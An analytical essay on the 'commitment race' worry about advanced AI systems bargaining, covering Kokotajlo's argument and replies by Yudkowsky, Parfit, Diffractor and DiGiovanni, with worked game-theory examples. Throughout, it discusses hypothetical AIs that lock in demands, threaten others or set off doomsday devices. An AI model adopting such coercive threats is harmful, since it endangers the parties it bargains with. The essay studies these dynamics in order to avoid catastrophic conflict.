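# Objections to the commitment race worry, and the conditions under which it dissolves

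## The commitment race argument and the premises it needs

A commitment race is a contest in which agents bind themselves to demands as early as they can, so that anyone who learns of a demand afterwards does best to give way. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People who work on AI safety apply it to future AI systems that might bargain over resources, or over what the next generation of systems will value. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) set out the worry in the form that later writers discuss, which is that advanced AI systems could bind themselves too soon, while they still know very little about each other, and end up in conflicts that are disastrous for everyone involved. He traces earlier discussion of the problem to 2009.

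Most replies to Kokotajlo deny one step in the argument without disputing the others. Two small games are enough to show the steps.

### Chicken and the ten dollars

In Chicken two drivers head straight at each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the game these payoffs, with driver A's number first:

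| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given the other's action. If B dares, A's best response is to swerve, since 1 beats −9. If B swerves, A's best response is to dare, since 5 beats 3. So there are two stable outcomes, each driver prefers a different one, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that each driver may honestly expect its preferred outcome, and has a reason to claim to expect it even if it doesn't.

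If A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see, B's only sensible option is to swerve, because A's car can no longer turn. A gets 5 and B gets 1. Having fewer options has made A better off, and the commitment race argument depends on this odd fact. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same time, both get −9.

Throwing out the wheel is a commitment, which is a step that removes or penalises an agent's own later options so that it will act in a stated way even when it would then prefer not to. A commitment is credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the hazards of many AI systems interacting, distinguishes being committed from being credible. If a driver throws out the wheel in the dark, she is committed, but the other driver can't see it and so doesn't believe it. She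 could also throw out a convincing spare, and the other driver would believe she was committed even though she could still steer.

The other game is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the money will accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who expects this keeps $9. But suppose that before the proposer makes an offer, the responder hands the decision to a machine that rejects anything below $9, and shows the machine to the proposer. The proposer's best response is now to offer $9 and keep $1, because the responder committed first.

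The responder's machine makes a committed demand, which is a demand for a given share backed by a commitment to accept nothing less. Two committed demands can add up to more than the amount available. If each player has a machine that accepts no less than $6, the demands total $12 when only $10 is available, and both players get nothing. This is a clash, in which the agents' commitments are incompatible and both agents carry them out.

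The same structure appears in more ordinary settings than a car crash. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes two people, Rita and Robert, who disagree about which restaurant to visit, whom to hire or which supplier to use. If Rita can commit to her choice through an AI assistant, the tie breaks in her favour, and Robert may feel coerced because he has fewer options.

A crash in Chicken doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose A thinks there is a one in ten chance that B has already thrown out its steering wheel, and is otherwise sure that B will swerve. Committing is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 on average, more than the 3 that each driver gets when both swerve. Committing is therefore a good decision ex ante, judged by what A knew when it chose, even though one time in ten it leads to a crash and is a bad decision ex post, judged by what turned out to be the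 case.

### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument concerns an agent that considers only the consequences still open to it. The agent doesn't care how its situation came about, for instance whether its options are poor because somebody acted maliciously. Kokotajlo calls it a consequentialist, but "narrow consequentialist" is a less misleading name, since philosophers use "consequentialist" more broadly.

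Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. (A threat here is a declared intention to do something costly to both sides unless the other complies.) He also calls them cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, and so give in to credible threats. When two such agents meet, the result depends on who committed first, because the latecomer treats the earlier commitment as fixed and chooses its best response.

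He grants that reputation usually keeps this in check. Even a narrow consequentialist will keep its lunch money if handing it over would invite more bullying next week. He expects reputation to be insufficient when the stakes are high enough or the reputational effects weak enough. He adds that an early mover can win even in repeated games, citing the folk theorem, a family of results showing that almost any division can be stable under repetition if each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself alone. This only partly supports his claim, because the theorem allows a lopsided division to persist but does not establish whether the first agent to commit will be the one who benefits.

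An agent commits "first" in a commitment race if the other agent learns of the commitment before settling on its own policy. Kokotajlo explains in *The Commitment Races problem* that clock time is only a helpful metaphor. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, making choices as it goes, and at any point a narrow consequentialist submits to the commitments it has learned of by then.

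*Open-minded updatelessness*, a post from July 2023, illustrates this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her behaviour perfectly. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. If her policy is to swerve when she sees the predictor dare, the predictor will dare, but if her policy is to dare anyway, the predictor will swerve. Although the predictor moves first in time, Alice's policy comes first strategically because the predictor's move is a response to it.

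Thinking about an opponent can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. If the agent works out that the other has already committed, it will yield if it is a coward, so it has a reason to commit before thinking very hard. Kokotajlo thinks this pressure is especially strong for agents that can make themselves updateless, which means following the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, even after learning things that make another action look better. Going updateless is like making many commitments at once. He also expects the pressure to be severe in acausal bargaining, where agents never communicate and each works from its own predictions of the other. Bluffing is impossible there because the others are in effect reading the agent's reasoning.

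A natural objection is that an AI clever enough to matter would see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo replies that such an AI would have a motive to learn more first, but also a motive to commit early, and the second motive leads it to commit sooner, when it may not yet be clever in the relevant ways. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or taking the larger share and ending the game. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each does better by taking the larger share just before the other would.

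### Two ideas of bullying

In Kokotajlo's main example of how this goes wrong, both AIs want only to protect themselves. After thinking briefly about game theory, each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, with one covering any demand above the Nash bargaining solution and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and end up in all-out war.

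The two solutions are standard accounts of fair division. Nash's picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. They agree in simple cases but can differ when the value of extra units falls off differently for the two parties. Suppose there are ten units of some resource, A values every unit equally, and B values the first five equally but has no use for more. The Nash solution gives each party five units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A six and two-thirds and B three and one-third, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum.

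If A holds to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, A claims 6⅔ units and B claims 5, for a total of 11⅔ out of the 10 available. Each can cite a respectable theory on which the other is demanding more than its fair share. If they swap theories, A claims 5 and B claims 3⅓, which leaves some of the 10 units unclaimed. So a disagreement about fairness does damage only when each side's principle favours that side. This is somewhat reassuring if agents acquire their principles at random, but much less so if they choose them with their own share in mind.

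A more recent version of the worry doesn't need a dispute about fairness. In April 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* described two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each AI can verify the other's demand only some time after it is locked in, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out. An obvious fix is for each AI to demand 60% unless the other turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies catastrophic conflict between AIs, doubts that this is enough. Each AI may reason that a commitment known to be conditional will invite high demands, and so make an unconditional one. This is probably the strongest version of the worry. Neither AI has to be foolish, but there must be a delay in verification and a belief that holding firm gets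 a better outcome.

Kokotajlo claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. He describes his post's claims as strong but "vaguely stated and weakly held". He doesn't call disastrous commitments the default outcome, and he says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. He claims that the stakes are high enough for the problem to deserve far more thought than anyone had given it, and in a note added in September 2020 he ranked it among the most important things to be thinking about. To contradict him, a critic would therefore have to show not just that disaster is unlikely, but that it is unlikely enough, given the stakes, for the problem not to deserve that much thought.

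### The six premises

The argument needs all of the following:

1. Agents can bind themselves.
2. Others find out about the commitment in time to respond to it.
3. Those who find out yield.
4. The gain from being early exceeds the cost of committing in ignorance.
5. Early commitments are often incompatible.
6. Clashes do great harm, and nobody can repair it afterwards.

The commitment race argument assumes that agents can bind themselves, which humans are bad at doing. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine a toddler who could really commit to it. He also once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he failed to bind himself to it. Software may be different, since an AI could in principle alter its own code. People have also built machines to make commitments binding.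 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated. The report adds that such a commitment may be credible only so far as no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand control to machines. Doubts about this premise tend to be more about whether an AI's commitment would be credible than whether it is possible. An AI that can rewrite its code once can perhaps rewrite it back, and how current AI systems respond to threats is some evidence of how firmly they keep commitments.

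The objection from invisible commitments targets the premise that others learn of the commitment. If B doesn't see A throw the steering wheel out of the car, perhaps because B arranged not to look, or can't tell whether it was a spare, A has gained nothing and can no longer swerve to avoid a crash.

The argument needs the premise that agents who find out about a commitment will yield to it, as the cowardly side of Kokotajlo's agent does. The best-known objection denies this. It holds that a sensible agent follows a refusal rule, rejecting unfair committed demands often enough that making them brings no gain. The objection from reputation challenges the same premise, because an agent with many future counterparts loses more by yielding than the single bargain shows. But even a few agents who never yield change the calculation. *Open-minded updatelessness* adds a "crazy" predictor to Alice's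 game, who dares whatever her policy is. If Alice thinks this type is likely enough, she does better to swerve when she sees the predictor dare.

Let *p* be the chance that the other party will dare no matter what. With Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payoffs, being committed to dare is worth 5 − 14*p* on average. Being known to give way is worth 1, because the other party then dares whether or not it was committed to. Committing to dare is therefore better on average when *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%. At *p* = 1/4, an agent that commits accepts a one in four chance of a crash to raise its average from 1 to 1.5, although both parties could have had 3 by swerving. This is a simple example of the incentive to commit hastily, and it depends on the agent having *p* roughly right.

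An agent that commits early may be badly wrong about *p* and may have missed whole possibilities, such as attitudes to fairness that it has never conceived of. According to the objection from the value of waiting, this ignorance is harmful enough to make agents patient, particularly those that can bind themselves and so can't take back a mistake. Norms and penalties from third parties also count against the same premise, because they reduce the possible gains from committing early.

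Some people dispute the premise that commitments will be incompatible, because they expect capable agents to converge on similar ideas of fairness, or at least to refuse unfair demands in similar ways. Modest demands don't guarantee compatibility. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI that demands 50% no matter what still clashes with a counterpart that demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it.

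The argument also assumes that clashes between commitments would be very harmful. A clash loses the players ten dollars in the ultimatum game but means war in Kokotajlo's story, and how bad real clashes would be is disputed. Critics can argue that most would be small, or that the parties could renegotiate before carrying out their commitments. They can also point out that threats between people rarely end in catastrophe, though Kokotajlo thinks human threats are a poor guide to what AI systems could do.

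### Dissolving the worry and limiting it

An objection dissolves the worry if it shows that no agent has a reason to race. It limits the worry if agents may still race, but races are rare or clashes do little damage. Writers on the subject move between these two claims. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 (ASI is artificial superintelligence), first tried to dissolve the worry by arguing that an agent can easily resist the other side's influence if it avoids simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days the author found a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the smaller claim that, if both sides do race and their demands overlap a little, the proposed scheme keeps the overlap from escalating into disaster.

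The premises divide in the same way. Those about binding, discovery, yielding and a net gain from haste together give agents a motive to race. If any of these is false and agents know it, they lose that motive. The premises about incompatible demands and lasting harm explain why racing would do damage. If such demands and harm are rare, agents still race, but the racing matters less.

A refusal rule removes the incentive to commit early only if agents know that others follow it. An agent commits early because it believes others will yield, even if that belief is false. If an early AI system expects everyone to yield, and everyone in fact follows a refusal rule, it will still commit, and its counterparts will not always yield.

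## Refusing to reward a committed demand

An agent gains by committing first only if others then give it what it demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, centred his reply to Kokotajlo on this point. In his view, commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. A sensible agent doesn't hand over more because the other side has bound itself, so committing first brings no advantage.

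Kokotajlo mostly agrees. The bullies and cowards in *The Commitment Races problem* are narrow consequentialists, and he expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these cases well. He is less sure that people will build such agents. If asked today how to choose rationally, experts would probably say that an agent should choose its best response. Developers might deliberately build an AI to follow this rule, or the AI might absorb it from its surroundings while still immature. Best-responding also works well in many ordinary situations, so the AI might have no reason to drop it until it is already thinking about commitment races.

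### The refusal rule

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, imagines a responder who thinks the fair way to split $10 is $5 each. If she accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will offer her very little. If she rejects everything below $5, she gets nothing from a proposer who honestly believes $4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky suggests that she reject unfair offers just often enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making them.

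Call the proposer's demand *d*, and let *f* be the share that the responder thinks is fair for him. If she accepts with probability *p*, he gets *p* × *d* on average. She wants this to be slightly less than *f*, so she accepts with a probability just under *f*/*d*. With $10 to split and *f* at $5, this gives:

| Proposer demands | She accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average | Her average | Her average if she always accepted |
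|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 (83%) | just under $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 5/7 (71%) | just under $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 5/8 (63%) | just under $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 5/9 (56%) | just under $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

Each refusal costs her money. Compared with always accepting, she gives up an average of 67 cents against a demand of $6 and 44 cents against a demand of $9. The average cost peaks at about 86 cents, for demands near $7, and then shrinks because very large demands leave her little to lose. Compared with a fair split, she loses an average of $1.67 against the $6 demand and $4.44 against the $9 demand. The proposer still averages almost $5, so neither of them gets the money she loses.

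Yudkowsky raises *f*/*d* to the power 1.01 so that the proposer isn't quite indifferent between demands. The proposer's average payoff then falls slightly as the demand rises. It is about one cent below $5 for a demand of $6, and three cents below for a demand of $9.

Other rules would also remove the profit from unfair demands. A reader of Mikhail Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, which defends Yudkowsky's approach, suggested accepting any offer with a probability equal to the fraction offered. A proposer facing this rule also does best by offering half. But the responder accepts a $4 offer only 40% of the time and a $1 offer only 10% of the time. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts as often as possible without making unfair demands profitable.

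Some waste seems unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining method can both avoid waste and give the parties no reason to lie about what they want, and Yudkowsky was looking for a method that wastes as little as possible while keeping the incentives right. In his 2013 version, which uses no dice, an agent that thinks 100 each is fair would settle for 98 if the other side got 99, and for 96 if the other side got 98, so the other side never gains by pushing for a better deal. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this version by giving each player a set of outcomes it doesn't consider exploitative.

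People already refuse unfair offers, and more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In experiments Yudkowsky quotes, responders accepted an offer of $5 out of $10 96% of the time, $4 79% of the time and $1 only 20% of the time. Proposers who offered $1 therefore averaged $1.80, compared with $4.80 for those who offered $5. The exception was responders who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily someone overrides a wrong first answer. They accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer who kept $6 averaged $5.52 against them, more than an even split could have earned.

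The harshness may have a purpose. A rule that leaves the proposer only a few cents worse off can easily fail if some responders are pushovers who always accept and the proposer can't tell who they are. If one responder in a hundred is a pushover, demanding $9 earns more on average than asking for $5, even when the other ninety-nine follow Yudkowsky's formula exactly. The others can compensate by refusing more often. With one pushover in ten, they would have to accept a $9 demand about 51% of the time instead of 55%. But once more than five responders in nine are pushovers, demanding $9 earns more even if everyone else always refuses.

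### Committing earlier, and hitting back

The rule doesn't depend on when the proposer committed. A proposer who bound himself to $9 ten years ago, before the responder had thought about the matter, has the same five-in-nine chance as one who did it this morning. Coming first in Kokotajlo's sense doesn't help him either, because a refuser can learn of the commitment at any point and still respond as it would have anyway.

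The rule also applies to the proposer. If the responder relies on a machine that rejects anything below $9, as in the previous section, Yudkowsky would have the proposer offer $9 at most 55% of the time. If the proposer always gave in, every responder who could build such a machine would have a reason to.

Whether this is rational depends on the decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent should consider only what its action will cause. Rejecting a $1 offer makes the responder $1 poorer, so she should accept it. She should also accept under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence of, because she has already seen the offer. Under the family of theories that Yudkowsky favours and calls logical decision theory, she should take into account that the proposer may have predicted her answer before choosing his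 offer. If he has, her policy affects what she is offered as well as whether she takes it.

Agents who refuse to reward committed demands may still make large demands themselves. A responder who reasons in Yudkowsky's way will reject anything under $9 from a proposer who simply best-responds, so he will offer her $9. Refusers therefore take most of the money when they meet narrow consequentialists. Yudkowsky expects a nearly fair split only when two refusers meet, and he admits that nobody has derived this result from a formal theory. A simple instruction to do whatever one would have committed to in advance doesn't produce it, because both sides would want to have committed to demanding $9. The refusal rule therefore rests on an argument about incentives, which is persuasive mainly because its arithmetic is so simple.

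Refusal is also much milder than the punishment that leads to war in Kokotajlo's story of the two AIs. Yudkowsky says he isn't locked into warfare with anyone who demands $6 instead of $5. He rejects working out what the other side would hate most and threatening to do it. In his novel, quoted in Samin's post, children split twelve sweets, and an older child explains that they should accept a 7:5 split slightly less than six times in seven. They shouldn't try to destroy everything the other child hoped to gain, since the unfair offer could be an honest mistake. Two refusers who honestly disagree about fairness will lose some of their deals, but neither has reason to escalate.

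In some games, though, the refusal itself does harm. In Chicken, refusing to yield to a committed driver means crashing. With the payoffs given earlier, the other driver must dare with a probability just over (5 − 3)/(5 + 9), or one in seven, to bring his average below the 3 he would get if both swerved. Her own average against him is then about −0.43, compared with 1 if she always swerved. If a crash gave each of them −100, she would need to dare only about 2% of the time, because a smaller risk of a worse crash is enough to deter him.

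The rule gets harder to apply when the proposer can make another offer after a refusal. If the responder treats each offer separately, the proposer can open with an insulting one and raise it slightly after every refusal until she happens to accept. If she resolves never to consider a second unfair offer, he can demand $9, which she accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if she refuses, for an average of about $7. The remedy suggested in the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* is for her to reject every opening offer from such a proposer, explain the policy to him, and randomize only over his final offer. One reader was unconvinced, because people also return with better offers for honest reasons, such as discovering that their alternatives were worse than they had thought. The responder often can't tell this from a tactic.

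She also has to know what the proposer loses when she refuses. If he can easily get the same deal from someone else, he loses almost nothing.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

The philosopher Derek Parfit had discussed much of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he distinguished threats from warnings. If I say that I will do something unless you comply, it is a warning if doing it would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is giving a warning, since it would rather have the house than an unpaid loan. The refusal rule should not apply to a warning like this.

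Parfit imagines people who are transparent, so they can't deceive each other about their dispositions, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even at a cost to himself. The others believe him, so he can claim the largest share of anything they produce together. He could even enslave them by threatening to destroy everyone. Parfit's answer is for the others to become threat-ignorers, who ignore threats even when they know that this will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, because he would only end up having to carry out the threat.

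In a case Parfit calls My Slavery, two such people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other work for him by repeatedly threatening to set it off. Killing him wouldn't help, since the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. But if the slave can make himself a threat-ignorer, and the bomber can see that he has, the slavery ends. There is a small risk that the bomber will make a new threat, though doing so would clearly be bad for him. Parfit thinks the slave would be rational to take this risk.

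In the sequel, How I End My Slavery, both men are unlucky. The bomber forgets for a moment that the other man has changed, sees him pick a coconut, and threatens to blow them both up unless he hands it over. The threat-ignorer refuses, even though he knows what will happen, and they both die.

Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but that it is irrational to act on it here. Refusing is disastrous for the man who refuses and better for no one. Parfit is willing to call him "rationally irrational", meaning that he acts irrationally because of a belief that it was rational for him to adopt. The belief might still be false, just as the Earth would not be flat even if, on some theory of rationality, people had reason to make themselves believe that it was.

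People who evaluate policies instead of single acts reply that the slave's only choice was whether to be someone who refuses. The explosion was an unlikely risk of that choice, and he had already taken it into account. If he were willing to drop the policy whenever it turned out badly, he would never really have had it, and because he is transparent, he couldn't hide that. Parfit would probably answer that this only explains why the slave refuses, and doesn't give him a reason to refuse once the bomber has made the threat and there is nothing left to deter. The two sides are answering different questions, one about what to do now and the other about what sort of agent to be, and I don't think either answer shows the other question to be confused.

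For commitment races, the practical question is which agents can keep a disposition to ignore threats. Parfit assumes that nobody could become a threat-ignorer without coming to believe that ignoring threats is rational. An AI that shared Parfit's view that ignoring a committed threat is irrational, and could reconsider at the last moment, would give in, and anyone able to predict this would threaten it.

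Yudkowsky's rule requires refusing threats less often than Parfit's threat-ignorer does. The bomber gains a coconut if his threat works and loses his life if it fails, so even a tiny chance of refusal makes the threat not worth making. Under the rule, the man he threatens would almost always hand over the coconut. Repeated threats could still get that man killed, since the tiny chances of refusal add up, but a bomber who understood the rule would have no reason to keep making them.

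### Agents that turn themselves into rocks

Refusing is meant to influence the other side's decision, so it seems pointless if the other side doesn't make decisions. If the proposer were replaced by a rock with "$9" painted on it, no policy of the responder's could change the number, and refusing four times in nine would just lose her money. But if responders give way to rocks for this reason, a proposer can get $9 by turning itself into something like a rock.

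A reader of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* answered that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. The rock can no longer decide anything, but the responder is negotiating with whoever created it. Hiding the rock's origins doesn't help for long. If most rocks in ultimatum games are the remains of greedy agents, responders will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The agent predicted that others would give way to rocks, but this stops being true when enough agents exploit it.

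Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between a robot that someone designed to demand $9 and a natural feature of the world. A farmer shouldn't turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. Ordinary people seem to make this distinction too. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were much more willing to accept $2 when they knew the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. If they had only disliked unequal outcomes, the reason for the low offer wouldn't have mattered.

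Samin's readers asked him how to tell a committed demand from an ordinary obstacle. A driver should obviously swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, or an animal too dim to predict what anyone will do. Samin agreed, but he would not swerve for a boulder that someone had sent because they expected drivers to swerve. Another reader pointed out that an agent doesn't have to commit itself, since it can send something else that is unable to yield. Companies do this when they put a customer on the phone to an employee who has no authority to negotiate. The customer can deal with this case by treating the employee as part of the company, provided that the customer knows who sent her.

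A responder often won't know whether a rock with "$9" painted on it is natural or manufactured. If she refuses both, she loses an average of 44 cents on every natural rock, and refusing those deters nobody. If she gives way to anything that looks natural, she rewards people who disguise manufactured rocks well. Refusing too often loses her little in the ultimatum game, but it would be reckless if she were facing a boulder.

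*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has a flaw in a harder case, which its author found and which led to the retreat described earlier. Suppose an agent refuses all rocks except those that became rocks without knowing that it would make this exception. Giving way to them seems harmless, because by definition the exception didn't encourage them. But then an agent can win by becoming a rock in ignorance, so agents may be rewarded for not thinking. As a possible way out, the author suggested that even a simple mind may share some basic patterns of reasoning with a complex one, which would let it anticipate refusal without simulating the refuser in detail. That is plausible for some pairs of agents, but nobody has shown that it holds in general.

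### Bargaining solutions that resist threats

The refusal rule starts from a fair split. In games more complicated than dividing $10, some standard ways of calculating a fair split themselves reward threats. In 2022, a researcher who writes under the name Diffractor tried to find a method that doesn't reward them.

For example, suppose Alice can do nothing except pay Bob, and Bob has two options. One gives him 40 and Alice nothing, and the other gives him 30 and Alice 70. An established method called the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive") first works out what would happen in an all-out fight, in which Bob tries to maximise his lead over Alice. He would take the 40 and leave her with nothing. The two then choose the option worth 100 in total and split the gain over the fight equally, so Bob ends up with 70 and Alice with 30. Now suppose Bob also has a third option, which gives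 him 40 and Alice −100. He would choose it in a fight, so the same calculation now gives Bob 120 and Alice −20. The new option gains Bob 50, even though he has no reason to use it except to harm Alice.

Diffractor's alternative is the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It is based on what Bob would get if he did what was best for himself, which is 40 with or without the weapon. Alice pays him just enough to make him slightly prefer the option worth 100 in total. The weapon therefore doesn't change the split, which is 40 for Bob and 60 for Alice.

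For games of this simple kind, Diffractor proved that no other solution satisfies five conditions:

- Each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing option changes nothing.
- The players don't leave any gains unclaimed.
- Bob is never worse off for having more options.
- Giving Bob a free way to hurt Alice changes nothing.

With several players, the ROSE value averages over the orders in which they might move, with each player claiming what it adds to the total that those before it could secure. Diffractor proved that these values stay the same if everyone is given buttons that destroy other players' payoffs, however powerful the buttons are. Each player still gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the two-player version, if both players take a self-serving view of what is fair and each holds the other to it using Yudkowsky's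 rule, they reach a wasteful outcome. An equal split of the gains from moving off that outcome gives the ROSE value.

The theorem about buttons covers only harm that the victim can't avoid by changing its behaviour. A player can still gain from a conditional threat, which harms the other player only if that player picks an option the threatener dislikes. Under the ROSE value, the reward for such a threat is proportional to what the threatener gains from it, and making the threatened harm worse doesn't increase the reward. This improves on the CoCo value. But a committed demand is itself a conditional threat, since both sides lose out unless one gives way, so the theorem doesn't cover the central case in commitment races. Diffractor later reported another solution that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, though it still needed a lot of work.

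### Agents that are already bound

Refusal and threat-resistant bargaining both work on agents that haven't yet decided what to demand. Kokotajlo points out that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, so an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them. It can still suffer terribly if other agents carry out their threats at a loss to themselves.

An agent that has bound itself to demand $9 may have reasonably expected most of its counterparts to yield. But it can't lower its demand when it meets a refuser, and four times in nine they both get nothing. Whether refusing makes sense therefore depends on how many agents are already bound. If the rest adapt to whomever they meet, they demand $9 from those who yield and $5 from those who refuse. Compared with yielding, a refuser then gains $4 from each agent that adapts and loses an average of 44 cents to each that is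 bound, so refusing is better unless more than about 90% of agents are bound. In Chicken, with the payoffs used above, the threshold is about 58%.

These thresholds are high, but they assume that a crash hurts both drivers equally. Suppose the refuser loses 100 in a crash and the other driver still loses only 9. She still has to dare one time in seven to deter him, but each time she meets a driver who is already bound, she now loses on average over 14 more than she would by swerving. Refusing then stops being worthwhile once about 12% of drivers are bound. Refusing hurts her most when the other driver has the least to lose in a crash, and such drivers also risk the least by binding themselves early.

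## Whether other agents would refuse in the same way

A refusal rule deters only agents who take the refusal into account before they settle on a demand. The main reply to Yudkowsky is that many agents might not do this, for much the same reason that a refuser doesn't adjust to them. DiGiovanni argued this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), where he calls the refusal rule the Fair Policy.

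DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and he doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. He objects to how confidently people offer the Fair Policy as a complete solution.

### What the Fair Policy assumes

DiGiovanni grants for the sake of argument that any two agents who want a symmetric division (one that treats both sides alike) will pick the same one. He argues that even then, the Fair Policy prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if those who don't adopt it will best-respond to those who do.

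Nearly all agents might adopt the Fair Policy if they could discuss it first. But agents in a commitment race commit before they communicate, so each would have to arrive at the policy alone. DiGiovanni thinks this would require virtually all of them to converge on one decision procedure, and to reason that by choosing the Fair Policy they in effect make their counterparts choose it too. Identical copies of a program could reason this way because they all reach the same conclusion, but it is much less clear that AIs with different origins could.

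People usually expect convergence because they think capable agents will all find the most effective methods. DiGiovanni accepts this for many problems, but bargaining is unusual because a method's effectiveness depends on who else is bargaining. An AI that has dealt mostly with pushovers will have learned to ask for a lot, while one that has dealt mostly with refusers will have learned to ask for half, even if both are very capable. AIs may also face high-stakes bargains before they are capable enough for the convergence argument to apply. Two AIs that endorse the same decision theory can still model a situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

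DiGiovanni also does not think that competition will weed out agents who reason differently from Yudkowsky. An agent benefits when others see something about it that leads them to treat it better, and a causal decision theorist can get this benefit by making a visible commitment. But if others will choose their demands without seeing the commitment, an agent gets no such benefit from committing to a fair share, so DiGiovanni thinks competition will do little to favour agents that do so. He also cites research showing that some reinforcement learning algorithms push agents towards causal reasoning.

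Alternatively, counterparts might best-respond to the refuser's policy. A proposer who knows that he faces Yudkowsky's rule, and wants only to maximise his own share, will ask for half. But the refuser deliberately avoids choosing her policy in response to his, because that would let him exploit her. DiGiovanni asks why she should be confident that the proposer won't do the same. The proposer may expect many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and make one without checking whether she is among them.

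Philosophers had already encountered this problem. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) discusses a rule that evaluates each strategy by supposing that the opponent will foresee it and respond as well as he can. Under this rule, each driver in Chicken should go straight, because an opponent who foresaw that would swerve. If both drivers follow the rule, they crash. A driver may reasonably believe that if she is going to drive straight, the other driver expects it, because he knows what a rational driver would do. But it doesn't follow that if she *were* to drive straight, he would have expected it.

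Gibbard compares this to a man who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by giving the correct total. He is good at arithmetic, so if he is going to answer $130, then $130 is the right answer, but that gives him no reason to answer $130.

The Fair Policy is less fragile than the rule Gibbard criticises. If two agents each wrongly assume that the other will adjust, but ask for only half, they still get half each. The mistake makes them worse off only when they meet an agent who asks for more. And if the other side really can read an agent's policy before choosing its own, assuming that it will adjust is not a mistake.

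One of DiGiovanni's readers made a similar point. An agent could expect its counterpart to refuse a high demand even if the two reason differently, because it might have simulated the counterpart or have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities are important. But he pointed out that an agent committed to a high demand can use the same reasoning in reverse, expecting others to see its commitment and lower their own demands. Insisting on a fair share from everybody is also risky if some agents may already have committed to high demands. These replies defeat the claim that capable AIs would *always* avoid catastrophic conflict, which was DiGiovanni's target, but they don't show that such conflict is likely.

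### When both sides think they are being fair

Even if everyone adopts the Fair Policy, they may disagree about what is fair. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and each thinks its fair share is 6. A demands 6. B thinks A's fair share is 4, so it accepts with a probability just under 4/6. A then averages about 4 and B about 2.67, so they lose about a third of the total value even though neither is trying to take advantage of the other.

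The two agents lose less value when their disagreement is smaller. If A demands 5.1 and B thinks A should get 4.9, they lose only about 4% of the value on average. The loss rises to 18% at 5.5 and 4.5, and to 57% at 7 and 3. In Kokotajlo's story of the two AIs with different ideas of bullying, using the figures given earlier, A claims 6⅔ units and B thinks A should get 5. Under the refusal rule, B would accept about three times in four. That is much better than all-out war, provided that the two AIs lose only the deal when B refuses.

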